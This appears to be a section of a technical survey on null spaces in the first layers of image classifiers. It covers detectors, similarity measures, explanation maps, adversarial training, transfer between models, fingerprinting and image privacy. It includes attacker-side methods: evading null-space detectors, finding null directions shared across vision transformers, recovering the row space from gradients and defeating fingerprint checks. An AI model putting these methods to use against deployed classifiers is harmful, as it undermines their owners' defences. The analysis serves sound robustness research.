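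*Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) reviews null-space detectors and describes NuSA as a way to tackle adversarial inputs, but the experiments by Cook's team include no adversarial attacks. Their motivation was large changes that leave the output the same, rather than small ones that alter it. *Quantifying Overfitting* also describes a method by Wang and colleagues that uses a null space to split feature vectors, then calculates an angle to measure how unfamiliar an input is.

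The null part of an image is weak evidence of an attack when the attacker knows the weights, because the attacker can edit it freely without affecting the prediction. For instance, subtracting the null part of the perturbation δ leaves only δ_row, so the attacked image has exactly the same null part as the clean photograph. As shown earlier, δ_row always fits an ℓ2 budget that δ met, but it can exceed an ℓ∞ one.

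### Measures of image similarity

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares two images pixel by pixel. For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean squared difference)

in decibels, and a lower value means a larger difference. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares the features that a trained network computes for the two images. An LPIPS of zero means that the features are identical.

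Ozbulak and colleagues added null vectors with increasing multipliers β to 100 images and compared each result with its original. PSNR reflected the added perturbation, while LPIPS stayed at zero for every β. They conclude that relying on network features alone may be risky and that simple measures such as PSNR are still useful.

LPIPS stays at zero only if it uses the network whose null vectors were added, or one that the same changes don't affect. The standard LPIPS software offers AlexNet, VGG-16 and SqueezeNet. The survey by Ozbulak's team lists no first-layer null vectors for SqueezeNet, and as noted earlier, AlexNet and VGG-16 probably have none for a whole image. First-layer null vectors therefore give an attacker no obvious way to alter an image file while keeping standard LPIPS at exactly zero. Ozbulak and colleagues don't say which network they used. If it was convolutional, they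 may have added the vectors to a table of image windows, as they seem to have done with ResNet-50.

PSNR has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the size of a change. It gives the same value for a null vector and an adversarial perturbation of equal length, and any change within 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30 decibels, whether or not it changes the label. Chen and colleagues conclude from null vectors that Euclidean and cosine distances between images may not reflect what a network treats as similar. A large null vector should count in a measure of visible damage, but not in a measure of the effect on one particular network.

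### Explanation maps

Explanation methods map the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. In the 2022 preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues state that two popular methods, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, produce the same maps for colliding images. In the 2026 article, they say that gradient-based methods produce matching maps only if they examine a layer after the collision. For null vectors of the first layer, we can work out what each method should produce.

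Let g be the gradient of a class score with respect to the first layer's output. Two images that differ by a null vector n have the same output there, so they also have the same g. The gradient with respect to the pixels is Wᵀg for both, so a map that shows only this gradient is identical for the two images, even though it is computed at the input, where they still differ. Ozbulak's team warns in the supplement that equal outputs don't imply equal gradients, using the example of x², which equals 4 at both 2 and −2 but has slopes of 4 and −4 at those points. That can happen when images collide in a nonlinear layer, but not when they collide in a linear first layer.

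| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of adding n |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | Shows how fast the score changes with each pixel value | None |
| Grad-CAM | Weights a layer's feature maps by their average gradients | None at the first layer's output or later |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline by an average gradient | Changes individual pixels, but not the total |
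| Score-CAM | Multiplies the image by masks and compares the resulting scores | Can change the map |

Integrated Gradients uses G, the gradient averaged along the straight path from the baseline, often a black image, to the photograph. Adding n changes the map at pixel value i by nᵢGᵢ. These changes add up to zero because G lies in the row space. In the three-input network with a baseline of zero, the inputs (0.46, 0.49, 0.20) and (0.52, 0.55, 0.14) have the maps (0.46, −0.49, 0) and (0.52, −0.55, 0). Both maps add up to the score of −0.03.

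Score-CAM runs the model on masked copies of the input, which contain a masked version of n. This masked version usually isn't a null vector, so the maps are sure to match only if each mask is constant within every window. Ozbulak and colleagues instead state that the maps are identical because Score-CAM uses only forward passes.

The supplement shows Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 that differ at the first convolution and match in four later groups of layers. If the first-layer outputs are identical, the maps taken from those outputs should match too, so the software may have used the layer's input instead.

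### What a network learns from extra copies

Null-space copies take little computation to generate, so a developer might use them as additional examples in adversarial training. To see how they affect training, let x′ be an adversarial example and u = Wx′ + b the first layer's output, and let g now be the gradient of the loss with respect to u.

The copy x′ + n has the same u and the same g. It therefore gives the same gradients for b and for every weight in later layers. Only the gradient for W differs:

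g(x′ + n)ᵀ = gx′ᵀ + gnᵀ

For the later layers, adding nine copies of x′ is the same as giving x′ ten times as much weight, so the copies give these layers nothing new to learn from.

After a gradient step with learning rate η, the extra term gnᵀ changes the first layer's response to n from zero to −η‖n‖²g. For this example, the change lowers the loss, so adding n, an arbitrary pattern, now pushes the prediction towards the correct label. If the developer adds both x′ + n and x′ − n to the training data, the extra terms cancel, and the pair gives the same total gradient as two unaltered copies of x′.

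That cancellation holds only while n is a null vector, and ordinary training can stop n from being one. A training step on x′ alone changes the response to n by −η(x′·n)g, which is zero only if x′ is perpendicular to n or g is zero. For the three-input network with x′ = (0.46, 0.49, 0.20) and n = 0.06 × (1, 1, −1), this change is about four times as large as the one from the extra term. A layer shaped like DeiT-Tiny's always has a null space, but the null directions shift during training, so the developer has to keep recomputing them.

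Once the layer responds slightly to n, the pair does have an effect. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to u, the average loss for x′ + n and x′ − n is approximately

L(u) + ½(Wn)ᵀH(Wn)

When the loss curves upwards, this is smallest at Wn = 0, so training on the pair tends to keep the network insensitive to n. Liu and colleagues have a similar aim when they fine-tune transformers on approximate null vectors. But training on the pair doesn't make the network resistant to the original attack, which acts through the row space. To achieve that, the developer needs attacks with different row-space parts, such as those from new PGD runs.

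### Transfer to other models

A null vector of one model is usually noise to another because their weights differ. In the published version of their paper, Chen and colleagues describe such perturbations as "usually not transferable". Ozbulak and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that colliding images don't transfer between models, since the ResNets they compared share no basis vectors.

Two models' null spaces can overlap even when their basis vectors differ, because one space has many possible bases. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the same plane as (1, 1) and (1, −1), but the two bases have no vector in common. In each 147-dimensional window, an ordinary ResNet-50 and an attack-resistant one have null spaces of 84 and 83 dimensions, which must share at least 84 + 83 − 147 = 20 dimensions. The two models probably don't share null directions for a whole image.

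The overlap is more useful to an attacker in vision transformers. In both ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny, 576 of the 768 directions in a patch have no effect on the output, so the two models share at least 384 such directions. An attacker can find them by stacking the two weight matrices and computing the null space. Adding a shared null vector to a perturbation that fools both models leaves both sets of logits unchanged. Three models of this width must share at least 192 directions per patch, but four need not share any.

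In the modified ResNet-50 that Chen's team used, the null space has only 512 dimensions, out of 3,072 for the image space. Two null spaces of that size can easily share only the zero vector, so the team's view that shared vectors are rare is reasonable for that network.

Null vectors also transfer exactly between models that share a first layer. Developers often build several classifiers on one public image encoder. If they leave its first layer unchanged, an attacker can compute null vectors from the public weights and use them on all of the classifiers. The original perturbation still has to fool each classifier.

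The null-space search normally requires the first layer's weights, but pixel gradients can sometimes replace them. In DeiT-Tiny, the gradient for one image contains 196 vectors, one per patch, all in the same 192-dimensional row space. One or a few images could therefore be enough to recover the whole row space, and the null space is everything perpendicular to it. An attacker who can only query the model would have to estimate each gradient from about 150,000 small pixel changes, and errors in the estimates would make the two spaces harder to separate.

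### Null vectors as model fingerprints

Chen and colleagues use the lack of transfer to identify models. They took null vectors from two networks, left out any that worked on both, magnified the rest by a factor of 16 and added them to images. Each network's output stayed the same with its own vectors but changed significantly with the other's. They suggest users could track changes to a closed model this way. Liu and colleagues propose using the null space to show who owns a vision transformer, which would require no extra training.

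An auditor who has the original weights could send a service an image with and without a null vector and compare the outputs. A difference would suggest that the first layer or the preprocessing has changed. Matching outputs would show only that the vector still doesn't affect the output, because changes to later layers have no effect on the test. Someone who copied the model could defeat the test by altering W slightly so that the vector is no longer in its null space. The magnified vectors may also be hard to send as ordinary image files. If their entries started at up to 8/255, magnification would raise them to about half the pixel range, and clipping could add a component in the row space.

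### Hiding an image from people

Chen and colleagues also propose using null vectors to protect private images. A user who knows the model's weights adds a large null-space change to a picture before sending it to a server. The change makes the picture as different as possible from the original, but the server's model still gives the same prediction.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with the modified ResNet-50 and compared it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. SSIM, another similarity measure, is lower when two images share less structure.

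| Measure | Null-space change | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM (lower means better hidden) | 0.4719 | 0.6825 |
| LPIPS (higher means better hidden) | 0.2031 | 0.3007 |
| Loss of accuracy | 0% | 32.46% |

The null-space change hid the images better than noise did according to SSIM, but worse according to LPIPS. Its clear advantage is that it didn't reduce accuracy. But the noise is a weak standard for privacy, because people can often still recognise a picture with that much noise. The LPIPS value of 0.2031 shows that the measure didn't use the modified ResNet-50's own features, which would have given zero.

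Anyone with the weights can project the hidden image onto the row space and extract the original's entire row-space part. In this test, the row space has 2,560 of the 3,072 dimensions, or 83%. An attacker could estimate the missing 512 from what photographs usually look like. Chen's team argue that recovering the original is difficult even for someone with the weights, because infinitely many images could have produced the hidden one. The original is therefore not uniquely determined, but an approximate reconstruction may be enough to identify a face.

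A larger null space, such as that of Li and Short's digit classifier, would hide more of the image. The hidden image would still reveal at least as much as the first layer's output, because the server can compute that output from the image. The user could get the same prediction with at least as much privacy by running the first layer locally and sending only its output.
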